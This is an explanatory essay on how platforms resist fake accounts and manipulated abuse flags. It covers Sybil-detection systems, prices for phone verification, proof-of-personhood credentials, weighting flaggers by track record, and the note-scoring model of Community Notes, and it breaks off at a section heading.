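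SybilGuard and its successor SybilLimit use random walks, which move repeatedly from an account to one of its friends, chosen at random. If attack edges are rare, a short walk that starts at a real user will probably stay among real users. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of real users' friendships is with a fake. A ten-step walk then has about a 1% chance of reaching a fake. If the fakes held half of all friendships in the network, a very long walk would end at one about half the time. The fakes can be detected because short walks reach them much less often than very long walks do.

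SybilLimit guarantees that the number of fakes it accepts per attack edge grows only with the logarithm of the number of honest users. Tran and colleagues put this number at 10 to 30 in a network of a million users, so an attacker with 100 attack edges could get 1,000 to 3,000 accounts accepted. Without the limit the attacker might have a million, but even 1,000 is far more than most flag thresholds require.

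SybilRank ranks accounts for human review instead of accepting or rejecting them itself. It gives "trust" to some known real users and lets it spread along friendships for a small number of steps. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks accounts by the result, so that reviewers can start at the bottom. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) describes its deployment at Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with 11 million users. Almost all of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000.

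Tuenti had previously relied on its users, who sent it about 12,000 reports of abusive accounts a day. Only about 5% of the accounts its staff inspected were fake, so flags are an inefficient way to look for fake accounts. With SybilRank, Tuenti's staff could find 18 times as many in the same time. The reports about real accounts weren't necessarily wrong, because users were reporting abuse and real people can be abusive.

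The deployment is strong evidence that accounts at the bottom of the ranking are fake, but it provides little evidence about the possibly more dangerous fakes that befriended enough real users to rank higher.

### The fakes that made real friends

*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) had already cast doubt on the central assumption. It examined about 660,000 fake accounts banned by Renren, a Chinese social network with 120 million users. More than 70% of them had no link to any other fake. They had befriended real users instead, often popular ones who were less careful about accepting strangers.

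On average, real users accepted 26% of the requests that fakes sent, compared with 79% of those from ordinary users. The fakes still gained many links because they sent so many requests. The largest connected group contained 63,541 fakes with 9.8 million links to real users, or about 155 per fake. Links among the fakes seemed mostly accidental, because their operators' tools kept picking the same popular targets, some of which were themselves fake.

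Numbers like these make the guarantees above almost worthless. SumUp allows roughly one bogus vote per attack edge, so it limits fake accounts only if they outnumber the attack edges. With 155 attack edges per fake account, all of them could vote.

Cao and colleagues replied that SybilRank needs fakes to have few links to real users but does not need them to cluster together. That answers only half of the objection, since the Renren fakes had many links to real users. Their more useful suggestion is to run the system only on strong relationships, such as those between people who have each placed the other in a close circle. The Renren sample may also be unrepresentative. It includes only fakes that Renren caught, many of them because they behaved like spammers, and aggressive spammers probably add more strangers than other fakes do. Even so, Alvisi and colleagues cite Renren in *Communities,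 Random Walks, and Social Sybil Defense* as evidence of a "nontrivial gap" between the theory's assumptions and real attacks.

Later systems look at how the links form. Yang and colleagues built a detector for Renren based on how many friend requests an account sent, how many people accepted them, and whether its friends knew each other. In a test on 1,000 fake and 1,000 real accounts, a simple version with fixed cut-offs caught 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the real users. Renren then used an adaptive version to ban about 100,000 accounts in six months. It received about 1.5 complaints for every 100 bans, and nearly half of those that staff checked came from operators trying to recover their fakes. Some real users presumably gave up without complaining, so the true error rate is uncertain.

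Íntegro, a successor to SybilRank, tries to predict which real users are likely to accept friend requests from fake accounts and gives those users' friendships less weight (*Integro*). In a deployment at Tuenti, its precision was up to ten times higher than SybilRank's (Boshmaf, 2016). *Friend or Faux* (2020) tested SybilEdge on Facebook, which looks at whom a new account sends friend requests to and how those people respond. Given one fake and one real account, SybilEdge ranked the fake as more suspicious over 90% of the time, even when the accounts had sent only a few requests.

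All three systems depend on real people treating fakes differently from friends. They should keep working as long as that is true.

### What a fake account costs

Most large platforms ask new users for a phone number and text them a code. Sellers get around this with banks of SIM cards, and sell the codes to anyone who wants an account. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) introduces an index of these prices on more than 500 platforms. Between July 2024 and July 2025, the average price of one verification varied enormously by country:

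| Country | One verification | 1,000 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 |
| United States | $0.26 | $260 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $80 |

Prices also differed by platform, averaging $0.10 globally for X and Instagram and $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, but $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Sellers had millions of verifications in stock for Britain and the United States.

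At 10 cents each, the six fake accounts needed to reach a threshold of six flags cost 60 cents. The attacker can reuse them on the next target for free unless the platform has closed them, so catching accounts after their first attack can matter more than making them slightly more expensive.

The listed price understates what a working account costs. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another. If a buyer pays 10 cents for every attempt, including failures, each working account costs 48 cents at the 21% rate. Much of the difference in success rates came from the type of phone number. Many platforms now block virtual numbers, while a number on a physical SIM card looks much like an ordinary customer's.

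A verification also provides only a new account, which has little influence where newcomers have to earn it. Some operators appear to be preparing for this. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes more than 575,000 Facebook accounts, most of them dormant, that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan with scripts that created them in bursts. Meta believes the operator was storing them so that they would look old and legitimate when used, probably for scams. It also believes one group may have built the accounts for another to use, but could not rule out that a single group did both.

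Dormant accounts are hard to find because they send no friend requests and write no posts. SybilEdge and the Renren detector would have nothing to analyse, and users would have nothing to flag. Meta found these partly through signals at registration and partly through their names. Software had apparently assembled the names from Hindi letters without regard to the language, and some were unpronounceable, the equivalent of calling someone "SSSSS KKKKK". Any current chatbot could help an operator avoid this mistake. Meta's figure therefore shows that one operator could produce accounts on this scale, but not how many dormant accounts with better names remain undetected.

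### What AI adds

When a verification costs 10 cents, most of the cost of a convincing fake account is the labor of running it. Spending five minutes a day on each of 1,000 accounts, writing posts and answering messages, takes 83 hours of work a day, or about ten full-time employees. A language model can do most of this work. It can also give every account its own biography, opinions and writing style, and keep them consistent for months. Researchers call a group of such accounts an "AI swarm" if they pursue a common goal and adapt to the people they talk to.

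This undermines the assumption SybilRank depends on. Cao and colleagues designed it for fakes that are cheap to create and maintain and "thus unable to befriend many real users". An AI persona may be cheap and still make friends. If each of the 1,000 accounts befriends 20 real people, the operator has 20,000 attack edges, and SumUp's limit of about one bogus vote per edge no longer restricts the operator. Systems like SybilEdge would also work less well if people accepted friend requests from AI personas as readily as those from acquaintances.

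The evidence from real platforms is more modest so far. Cambridge researchers mention a botnet of 1,140 X accounts that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. Meta reports that influence operations use AI-generated personas to approach diaspora members in their own languages, and that scammers mass-produce profiles. Meta also removed a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that filled Facebook groups with AI-generated images to find victims for gift-card fraud. Users often took the images for ordinary junk and may never have reported them.

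However, Meta wrote in August 2026 that it had not yet seen attackers make extensive use of AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves. It regards its defenders' advantage as real but "likely not indefinite". Meta has an interest in presenting its defences as effective, and it is least likely to find the most convincing personas. No one has published a reliable count of AI-run accounts that real users have befriended, so it is unclear how far the friendship assumption has already failed.

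Some signs that an account is fake do not depend on how well its posts are written. The gift-card network, for instance, ran a very large number of accounts from a small number of devices. Meta argues that detection based on behaviour and technical traces works however convincing the content is. This is probably right for cheap, large operations. But the companies that sell verifications also sell ways to hide the origin of traffic by routing it through mobile networks, and an operator who needs only six accounts can afford a separate phone for each.

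### Phone checks, puzzles and fees

If platforms cannot reliably recognise fake accounts, they can try to make each one more expensive. Phone checks do this to some extent. They stop people who would open a second account on impulse, and they make simple scripts useless without a supply of phone numbers.

University of Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification, and they argue for stricter SIM regulation elsewhere. Britain outlawed SIM farms in April 2025. By September 2025, sellers had suspended verifications with Russian numbers after a Russian law banned registrations by third parties, but they still sold numbers from other countries. This seriously limits what national rules can do, because a Facebook account registered where numbers are cheap can flag posts anywhere. The number's country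 does matter on apps where other users can see it. In the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, probably because buyers needed local numbers. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram.

Phone checks exclude people who share a phone or cannot afford their own number. In countries that require photo identification for a SIM card, they also exclude people without papers. Users there may not realise that they are giving the platform a number the authorities can trace to their name.

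CAPTCHAs are puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Renren required one from users who sent 50 or more friend requests in a day, and Cao and colleagues suggest showing them to accounts that SybilRank considers suspicious. They can slow down a crude script, but they test only whether a human is present at that moment, not which human, so by Douceur's argument one person can solve them for any number of accounts in succession. AI models can now solve many of them too, and people with poor eyesight often struggle with them.

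A registration fee is harder to evade. Friedman and Resnick prefer it to a long sign-up process because a fee transfers money from one party to another, while a long process wastes everyone's time. But the fee has to be large enough to deter attackers. If the seller who charged $60 for an Instagram ban used six accounts for each ban, and the platform closed them afterwards, a fee of $10 per account would take all of the seller's income. If the accounts survived ten jobs, the fee would have to be $100 to do the same.

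Few honest people would pay even $10 for the right to report abuse, because they do it as a favour to others. Friedman and Resnick argue that a fee shuts out people who gain little from a service, even though the service could admit them at almost no cost. A social network would lose most of its flaggers long before it priced out the best-paid attackers. Fees make more sense in small communities whose members already pay to belong.

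### Identity documents and proof of personhood

Checking a passport or identity card raises the price much further, because an attacker has to find, forge or steal a document for each account. These checks come closest to the trusted authority that Douceur thought necessary, but he didn't explain how such an authority could ensure that each person gets only one identity. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, doing so takes a manual or in-person process in practice, which may be slow and expensive in a large system. The authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

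Document checks exclude people without valid papers and deter many who have them. Friedman and Resnick give the example of support forums for people with AIDS, which could not function if members feared that acquaintances might learn of their illness. Similarly, someone who flags a violent group, a local official or a former partner may face retaliation if their name comes out. Hiding the name from other users is not enough if the platform keeps it, because a hacker, a corrupt employee or a government can still get it.

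Friedman and Resnick therefore proposed that a certificate provider give each person exactly one identifier, unconnected to their name, for each "arena", such as a website or a group of related forums. Standard encryption techniques make this possible. With a blind signature, for example, the provider checks a person's documents and then signs a number it cannot see, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The person can later show the signed number to a website, which can check that the provider approved it, but even the provider cannot tell whose number it is.

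This is an early form of what people now call proof of personhood: evidence that an account belongs to one real person who holds no other, ideally without naming that person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea, largely in response to AI. The provider need not rely on documents. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises. Another proposal is to hold gatherings in many places at the same time and give each person who attends one credential. Nobody can attend two of them, so this meets Douceur's requirement that everyone take the test simultaneously. Iris scans exclude people who have no scanner nearby or are unwilling to use one, and gatherings are difficult for people who are ill, work shifts or live far away.

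If each person can have only one credential, an attacker who needs six flags has to find six people. That rules out a Sybil attack by a lone operator, but it doesn't prevent brigading.

Limiting each person to one credential also creates a reason to rent them. People who use the site themselves would give up their only account by lending a credential, and may lose it for good, but a large population includes many people who never use the site and would lose nothing. The trade in phone verifications suggests that middlemen would appear quickly. Rented credentials would probably cost more than 10 cents, because each person has only one to offer, but there is no good evidence of how much more. Requiring holders to renew their credentials in person would limit how long a stolen or rented one remained useful, but it would be less convenient for everybody else.

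Permanent identifiers also make wrongful penalties worse. At present, someone who loses an account to mass reporting can open another. If each person could have only one account for life, a wrongful ban would shut them out permanently, and attackers would have more reason to try to get people banned. A platform that adopted such a system would need a far better appeals process than the ones victims of mass reporting describe.

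Even if the encryption worked perfectly, all of a person's flags on one site would carry the same identifier, and the pattern might reveal who they are. Few people, for example, would report every post about one small village or one former colleague. Using a different identifier on each site at least prevents anyone from combining these patterns across the web.

A credential also can't show who is using an account. The account's owner could let an AI agent search for posts and report them all day, and each flag would come from a verified person's account. But credentials would make limits on the number of flags per account work much better than they do now, because the owner could not simply register another account.

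Platforms could let any account report a post to a human reviewer, but count only verified accounts towards the threshold that hides a post automatically. People who cannot or will not verify themselves would wait longer for a result, but they could still report abuse without giving anyone their name.

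## Weighing flaggers by their track record

Verified accounts can ensure that six flags come from six people, but those people may still be careless, mistaken or lying. A platform that keeps records of people's past flags can give more weight to flags from reliable people. The formula for the weight is simple, but its inputs are hard to get.

### What one flag is worth

Suppose 1% of the items on a site are harmful, and each flagger flags 80% of the harmful items they see (the hit rate) and 10% of the innocent ones (the false-alarm rate). Among 1,000 items, a flagger flags 8 of the 10 harmful ones and 99 of the 990 innocent ones. An item with one flag therefore has about a 7.5% chance (8 in 107) of being harmful.

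The sum is easier in odds. Before anyone flags an item, the odds of harm are 1 to 99. Each flag multiplies them by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. Three independent flags multiply them by 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, which makes the odds 512 to 99 and the probability of harm about 84%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a system can simply add up weights:

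weight of a flag = log (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

In base 2, this flagger's weight is 3, because each flag doubles the odds three times. Someone who flags harmful and innocent items equally often has a weight of zero. Someone who flags innocent items more often has a negative weight, so their flag is evidence that the item is fine.

If one operator sent all three flags, the second and third add no information because they were certain to follow the first. The three should count as one flag, which makes the probability of harm 7.5%. Even a 10% chance that the three accounts belong to one person, who otherwise judges posts like everyone else, would lower the probability of harm from 84% to 33%, because the three flags would then appear together on 54% of harmful items and 1.1% of innocent ones. To be as convincing alone as three independent flaggers, the operator would need a false-alarm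 rate of 0.16% instead of 10%.

Viewers who don't flag an item also provide evidence, but each provides very little because most never consider flagging. If only 5% of viewers stop to judge, an innocent post with 1,000 viewers gets about 5 flags and a harmful one about 40. Five flags from 1,000 viewers therefore suggest that the post is innocent, but a fixed threshold of five would hide it. Counting the viewers who didn't flag removes this disadvantage for widely read posts.

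Moderators rarely know a flagger's false-alarm rate, because they mostly check items that somebody has flagged. They do know what share of a person's flags were right, but that share also depends on how common harmful items are where the person flags. In the example, 7.5% of the flagger's flags are right on a site where 1% of items are harmful, and 89% are right in a section where half the items are harmful, even though the flagger's skill is the same. Discourse's reputation weights depend on how often moderators agreed with a user, so they will tend to favour people who flag in sections with a lot of spam. That is reasonable while those people stay there, but it overstates how much to trust them elsewhere.

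### Learning accuracy without an answer key

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate the raters' accuracy and the true answers together, and many later methods are variants of it. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Each rater has a table, called a confusion matrix, of how often they give each answer for each true answer. For flags, it contains the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The method starts with guesses at the true answers and the tables. It uses the tables to calculate how likely each item is to be harmful, then uses those probabilities to recalculate the tables, and repeats both steps until the fit to the data stops improving.

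Suppose three raters judge the same 100 posts. Two of them agree on 90, and the third agrees with each of the others about half the time. If the program starts from the majority vote, it gives the third rater hardly any weight in the next round, because that rater often disagrees with the majority.

The program estimates which posts are harmful and which raters are reliable from how the raters agree, without being given any correct answers. But the data fit equally well if these estimates are reversed, so that every harmful post is innocent and the best raters are the worst. Starting from the majority vote leads the program to one of these two solutions, which is the wrong one if most raters are wrong.

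*Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Ghosh, Kale and McAfee, 2011) shows that a platform can use crowd ratings to identify abusive items if it knows of one rater who is right more than half the time. It does not need to know exactly how accurate that rater is, or how accurate the others are. The model assumes that each item is either plainly abusive or not, that each rater's probability of being right is the same for every item, and that all ratings are independent. The main proof also assumes that everyone rates every item, but an extension lets people skip items at random.

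For every pair of items, their method compares the number of raters who gave both the same verdict with the number who gave them different verdicts. A rater who is right 80% of the time will be right about both or wrong about both in 68% of pairs, so they usually give two items of the same kind the same verdict. The figure is also 68% for a rater who is right only 20% of the time, so a consistent liar is as useful to the method as an honest rater. Ghosh and colleagues define a rater's competence as (2ψ − 1)², where ψ is the probability of being right. Competence is 0.36 for both of these raters and zero for someone who votes at random.

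The program splits the items into two groups using the signs of the entries in the leading eigenvector of the table of comparisons. It then uses the trusted rater's votes to identify which group is the abuse.

With high probability, the share of mistakes across n raters and T items is at most a constant times √(log n / nT), divided by the raters' average competence. This guarantee requires large n and T. One condition is that T exceed (2/γ²) log (4/η), where γ is the trusted rater's accuracy minus one half and η is the acceptable chance of failure. If that chance is 5%, T must be at least about 880 items when the trusted rater is right 60% of the time, and about 55 when the rater is right 90% of the time.

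Results in the simulations were better than the guarantee. With 1,000 raters who each rated about 5% of 5,000 items, errors fell to zero in at least 90 of 100 runs once average competence reached 0.3, the level of raters who are right 77% of the time. But the simulated raters followed the model's assumptions exactly, unlike real raters.

### Learning from expert checks

Platforms that employ reviewers do have correct answers for some stories. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called Detective that uses them. Every day it chooses a few news stories for an expert to check. It then updates the record of everyone who saw those stories, including those who didn't flag them, so it can estimate how often each user flags true stories as well as how often they flag fake ones.

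A user who has been right once may just have been lucky, so Detective starts every user from the same assumed range of accuracy and narrows it as evidence arrives. If it starts by treating every hit rate and every false-alarm rate as equally likely, a user who has flagged one harmful story and left one innocent story alone has a ratio of estimated hit rate to estimated false-alarm rate of 2. After 100 of each without a mistake, the ratio is 101.

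If the expert checks only the stories that current estimates rate as most harmful, the program may never learn that a little-known user is excellent. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove this with an example of two users, one known to be slightly better than chance and the other either always right or always wrong. A program that uses only its single best estimate of each user's accuracy can follow the first user forever, so its losses grow in proportion to time. Detective draws each user's accuracy at random from the range that the evidence still allows, so it occasionally tests the second user.

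A simulation tested Detective, a program that weighs users' flags by their track record, on 100 days of news spreading through a copy of a Facebook friendship network with 4,039 users. About a fifth of the 25 new stories each day were fake, and an expert could check five stories a day. A third of the users were right 90% of the time, a third 50% and a third 10%. Detective performed almost as well as a system that already knew which stories were fake, and it still worked when most users were spammers. A version that gave every user the same fixed weight got worse as the share of spammers increased. However, the spammers were wrong so reliably that, after a few checks, Detective could treat their flags as evidence of the opposite. Spammers who flagged accurately most of the time would have been a harder test.

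Evidence from real sites suggests that few people have a useful record. Moore and Clayton's 2008 study of PhishTank, where volunteers submit suspected phishing pages and vote on them, found that a few users did much of the submitting and voting, while most took part rarely. Experienced users also tended to be more accurate. A system can therefore learn a lot about a few users and almost nothing about the rest, and an attacker gains a great deal by controlling one of those few. Freeman's 2017 study of LinkedIn found that only a small number of users were good at spotting fake accounts and stayed good over time. For everyone else, past accuracy is a poor guide to whether their next flag will be correct.

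Facebook acknowledged in 2018 that it scored how reliably users flagged false news, based partly on whether fact-checkers had agreed with their earlier flags. It did not publish the formula, so outsiders cannot tell how much the scores improved its decisions.

### Good records can be spent

An account can flag spam accurately for months and then use the weight it has earned against an innocent target. The more a system favours reliable accounts, the more influence such a false flag has. If each rater is equally good at recognising harmful and innocent items, a rater's weight is log (ψ / (1 − ψ)), where ψ is the probability that the rater is right. A rater who is right 95% of the time then outvotes seven who are right 60% of the time.

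Ghosh and colleagues show that the risk of a wrong decision under this attack stays tiny if the attackers are few compared with the total competence of the honest raters. But the proof assumes that all of those raters vote on the target, so it doesn't cover a post that only ten people have seen. It also requires a huge amount of data. For 1,000 raters who are right 80% of the time, the formula gives no useful limit on the risk until each has rated about 200,000 items, although the simulations suggest that far fewer would be enough.

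One countermeasure is to keep checking flags at random, even from accounts with good records. Sandler and Muthukrishnan (2010) designed such a system for Google in *Monitoring Algorithms for Negative Feedback Systems*. A reviewer checks an account's first flag. As the account's flags prove correct, the chance of a check falls, and the system accepts unchecked flags automatically. If reviewers check a fraction p of flags, the system accepts an average of (1 − p)/p false flags before a reviewer catches one, whatever the flagger's strategy. The system keeps a running total of these estimated misses and sets the next p so that the total stays within a limit, such as 10% of the account's flags.

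At that limit, reviewers check 1 in 11 flags from an account with 100 correct flags. If the account's owner starts filing false flags, about ten get through before a reviewer catches one, and the chance of a check then jumps to 91%. Sandler and Muthukrishnan also apply the rule in reverse, to automatically reject most flags from people who are nearly always wrong. They replayed about 230,000 real flags from some 650 Google users who had each filed at least 50, and found that reviewers would have needed to check only about a third of the flags.

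This guarantee strongly limits a platform's overall error rate but does little to protect a particular victim. The account with 100 correct flags has a 91% chance of getting its first false flag through unchecked. Throwaway accounts can't exploit this, because a person checks each one's first flag, but a thousand of them would use up a thousand reviews. Feedback also takes time. Kayes and colleagues found that Yahoo Answers deleted most content with valid reports within a day and the rest within three days. If reviews take that long, an account can send many false flags before the first one counts against it.

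Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, borrowed an idea from prediction markets, which reward people for how much they improve a shared forecast. Suppose the forecast that a post is harmful stands at 10%, and a newcomer's vote would raise it to 50%. If the newcomer's influence limit is 5%, the forecast moves only 5% of the way, to 12%. Once the truth is known, the limit rises if the change improved the forecast and falls if it didn't. An account can therefore do no more damage than the good it has already done, plus a small starting allowance.

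The starting allowances of many fake accounts add up, so the platform has to make each allowance smaller, and honest newcomers then wait longer to gain influence. According to IGERT, an American graduate research programme, Resnick and Sami proved that no recommender system can avoid this delay. A system that withstands n fake raters must, in the worst case, discard about log n bits of information from each genuine rater, or about 10 bits for 1,000 fakes. In the example at the start of this section, each judgement carries about 0.02 bits on average, because most items are innocent and most judgements confirm that. An honest rater would therefore have to judge about 500 items to supply 10 bits. Resisting a million fakes would only double that to about 1,000 items, but somebody who reports two posts a year would never gain influence in either case.

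*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* presents a later protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do to an amount that does not depend on the total number of users. The guarantee holds simultaneously for several groups of honest users with incompatible tastes, which matters on a site whose users disagree about what is offensive.

### Colluders and copied answers

Colluders can build good records by confirming each other. Suppose half of all items are harmful, twenty honest raters are each right 70% of the time, and three colluders cast identical random votes. If they all rate enough items, Dawid and Skene's model fits the data better when it treats the colluders' votes as the truth, because the colluders always agree with each other while the honest raters often disagree. Starting from the majority vote may avoid this solution, but a search for the best fit would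 find it.

The method of Ghosh and colleagues comes close to the same mistake, because the twenty honest raters have a total competence of 3.2 (0.16 each), while three identical votes pull on the result with a strength of 3. Ghosh and colleagues prove that colluders add errors roughly in proportion to their number divided by the honest raters' total competence, so the method can tolerate a small fraction of colluders when the other raters are competent, but very few when they are mediocre.

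EigenTrust, a system for file-sharing networks, extends trust to users no expert has checked. Users score those they have dealt with, and the system scales the scores so that nobody can hand out more trust than anyone else. It then repeatedly passes trust along these scores until the totals settle. Starting from a set of trusted accounts can keep a closed ring of fake accounts from creating its own trust, in line with the results on Sybil attacks. But a colluder can earn real trust by giving honest users good service, then pass that trust to accomplices who provide no such service.

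*BayesJudge (2026)* describes a method related to Dawid and Skene's that combines human and AI judgements. In a test with 1,000 artificial items, two human raters and two AI judges, the researchers added a rater who answered "A" every time. The method identified the pattern, and its average uncertainty about the items hardly changed. But the test had no colluders, and a rater who never varies is about the easiest attacker to deal with, since a constant answer has a weight of log 1 = 0.

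Zhang and colleagues tested a harder case, in which raters copied their answers from a chatbot. They took real datasets in which paid workers had labelled online comments as hateful, offensive or toxic, or had chosen the better of two AI answers. They then replaced up to 20% of the workers with simulated cheats who submitted a language model's answers, and added others who answered at random or mostly gave the most common answer. Dawid and Skene's method worked well when few workers copied the model, but much worse as more did.

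The researchers' own method asks a chatbot the same questions as the workers and groups the questions by its answers. Among the comments that the chatbot called toxic, two workers who copied it will give matching answers about as often on different comments as on the same one, while two who read the comments themselves will match more often on the same one. The method therefore scores each worker by how often their answers match other workers' on the same comment, minus how often they match on different comments in the same group.

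Given one honest worker and one cheat, the new method ranked the honest worker higher 91% of the time on the toxicity labels, compared with 85% for Dawid and Skene's method. On the choices between AI answers, the figures were 85% and 68%. In the worst tenth of the mixtures, Dawid and Skene's method scored 41% or less on those choices, which is worse than chance, because it had begun to rank cheats above honest workers.

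The new method works best when the platform and the cheats use the same model. When the models differed, the copied answers often still matched human answers more closely than chance would explain. The method is also meant for lazy cheats who copy some answers outright, and it offers much weaker protection against someone who forms an honest opinion first and then blends it with the chatbot's. The experiments used GPT-4 and four weaker models, and the researchers expected the gap between models and people to keep shrinking. As it shrinks, copied answers will become harder to distinguish from careful ones.

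Flags copied from a chatbot's answers may well be accurate, but ten strangers who each ask the same chatbot whether to report a post supply little more evidence than one would. They share no operator, device or plan, so the usual searches for linked accounts would find nothing, and a system that treats them as independent will give their combined flags far too much weight.

### When honest people err together

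A system that scores people by their agreement with the majority counts the majority as right by definition, which gives everyone else a reason to hide their opinion. *Auditing the Auditors (2026)* studied Community Notes, where X judges contributors partly by whether they agree with the eventual outcome on each note. Contributors in the minority appeared to adjust their ratings towards the expected outcome and participated less on controversial posts. X's statistical model also became worse at predicting ratings. When people conform to protect their record, their ratings are no longer independent, so their agreement makes the consensus look stronger than it is.

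Flaggers who share political views can have a similar effect without planning it. *Distortions of political bias in crowdsourced misinformation flagging* (Coscia and Rossi, 2020) examined links that Italians shared on Facebook in 2017 and 2018. Nine of the ten websites with the most stories sent to fact-checkers were mainstream news outlets, led by the newspaper La Repubblica with 270, and the tenth was a satirical site. The fact-checkers judged the news outlets' stories true.

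Coscia and Rossi explain this with a simulation of about 16,000 users. Each story has a truthfulness t between 0 and 1, and d is the political distance between the story and the reader. The reader flags the story if d / (t + d) exceeds a tolerance limit. Suppose the limit is 0.3 and the reader is near one extreme, at 0.88 on a scale where the centre is 0. The reader flags an accurate, neutral story, because t = 1 and d = 0.88 give a score of 0.47. A mostly false story from the reader's own side, with t = 0.1 and d = 0.02, scores only 0.17 and escapes a flag. Neutral stories also reach more readers at the extremes, because more people are willing to share them. In the versions that best matched the Italian data, most flags landed on neutral, truthful stories.

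The simulation shows that this mechanism could produce the pattern, but the evidence that it did is weaker. In the simulation, more partisan outlets are less truthful by design, so neutral stories are accurate. Popularity also explains part of the Italian result. A website with ten times the traffic had only about 1.6 times as many stories checked, so the biggest outlets had fewer stories checked per reader than small ones. Coscia and Rossi reply that correcting for popularity would not be enough, because Facebook's software had already tried to remove mistaken flags before these stories reached the fact-checkers. That filtering also means the data cannot show how the original flags were distributed.

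Partisan flaggers can also be right. Users of Birdwatch, the early version of Community Notes, mostly flagged tweets from the other side. But professional fact-checkers agreed with them on 86% of a sample of 57 tweets that users considered misleading, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore Partisanship in Twitter Crowdsourced Fact Checking Program Birdwatch*. People may be good at finding their opponents' falsehoods while ignoring those of their own side. The sample is small, and it doesn't include falsehoods that nobody flagged.

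Expert checks can lower the weight given to people who flag accurate stories they dislike, but a single score per person hides this bias if the same people flag spam reliably. A separate record for each topic would help, although each record would contain fewer flags. Bias also affects more elaborate systems. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation (2025)* found in simulations that X's algorithm was highly sensitive to raters' preference for their own group.

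The weight of a flag can depend on whom it protects. In the first experiment by Enock and colleagues, on American party politics, participants flagged 50.5% of the abuse and 2% of the mild criticism aimed at their own party, compared with 43.8% and 0.5% for the other party. They were therefore about 25 times as likely to flag abuse as mild criticism when their own party was the target, and about 88 times as likely when the other party was. The second ratio is uncertain because the 0.5% rests on very few flags, but a flag that defends the other side appears to be considerably stronger evidence of abuse than one that defends the flagger's own.

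## Scoring by agreement between opposing camps

The bridging rule in Community Notes also relies on support from both sides of a disagreement. X infers who disagrees with whom from how raters rated earlier notes, without asking about their politics.

The raters are volunteers. According to *Be verified*, an explanation of the system on the forum LessWrong, they need an X account more than six months old, a verified phone number and no rule violations, and X admits eligible users periodically and at random. They rate each proposed note as "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", scored as 1, 0.5 and 0.

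### From ratings to a note score

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain that X's software predicts each rating by adding four parts:

predicted rating = global mean + rater leniency + note score + (rater leaning × note leaning)

The global mean, about 0.17, is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful. Rater leniency is how generous an individual rater is, and it also averages about 0.17. The leanings are positive or negative numbers that place raters and notes on a single scale, which usually corresponds to political orientation. The product of a rater's leaning and a note's leaning is positive if they are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The note score is the support that remains after accounting for leniency and leaning.

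If a note has a score of 0.30 and a leaning of 0.4, the predicted rating from a rater of average leniency with a leaning of 0.5 is 0.17 + 0.17 + 0.30 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.84. For an equally lenient rater with a leaning of −0.5, it is 0.44.

X has only the ratings, so the software estimates everything else. It chooses the values that bring its predictions as close as possible to the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on note scores as on leanings, so if either could explain why people like a note, the software attributes most of the support to leaning. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X repeats this calculation every hour for about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters.

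A note can appear once its score reaches 0.40, provided its leaning is between −0.5 and 0.5 and it has at least four helpful ratings from each side. If many raters report a specific problem, such as missing or unreliable sources, X raises the required score to 0.50. X locks the note's status two weeks after its creation.

### Why a large one-sided crowd fails

For a single note, the calculation amounts to fitting a line to points on a graph. Each point is one rating, minus the global mean and the rater's leniency, plotted against the rater's leaning. The line's slope is the note's leaning, and its height where the rater's leaning is zero is the note score.

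If all the raters have the same leaning, the points sit on top of one another, and many different lines pass through them. The penalties then decide between these lines, and they favour a steep one with a low height at zero. The table applies X's penalties to raters of average leniency with leanings of 0.5 or −0.5, all of whom call the note helpful:

| Raters | Note score |
|---|---|
| 10 from one side | 0.21 |
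| 100 from one side | 0.28 |
| 1,000 from one side | 0.29 |
| 7 from each side | 0.40 |
| 20 from each side | 0.54 |

The score never exceeds 0.293, however many people join the one-sided crowd. The note with 1,000 supporters drops to 0.16 if 100 people from the other side then call it unhelpful.

A crowd closer to the centre raises a note's score more. A thousand supporters with a leaning of 0.3 would bring the score to about 0.45, which is above the threshold. The other checks would still stop the note, because its leaning would be about 0.68 and nobody from the other side would have rated it helpful.

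Community Notes makes little use of the reputation weights described above. It removes raters if fewer than two thirds of their ratings match the eventual outcome. But Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that the model gives all remaining raters equal influence after accounting for their leaning. They propose also estimating each rater's quality. That could let X decide on a note with fewer ratings, though a rater with a good record would become more valuable to an attacker.

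### Waiting for more ratings

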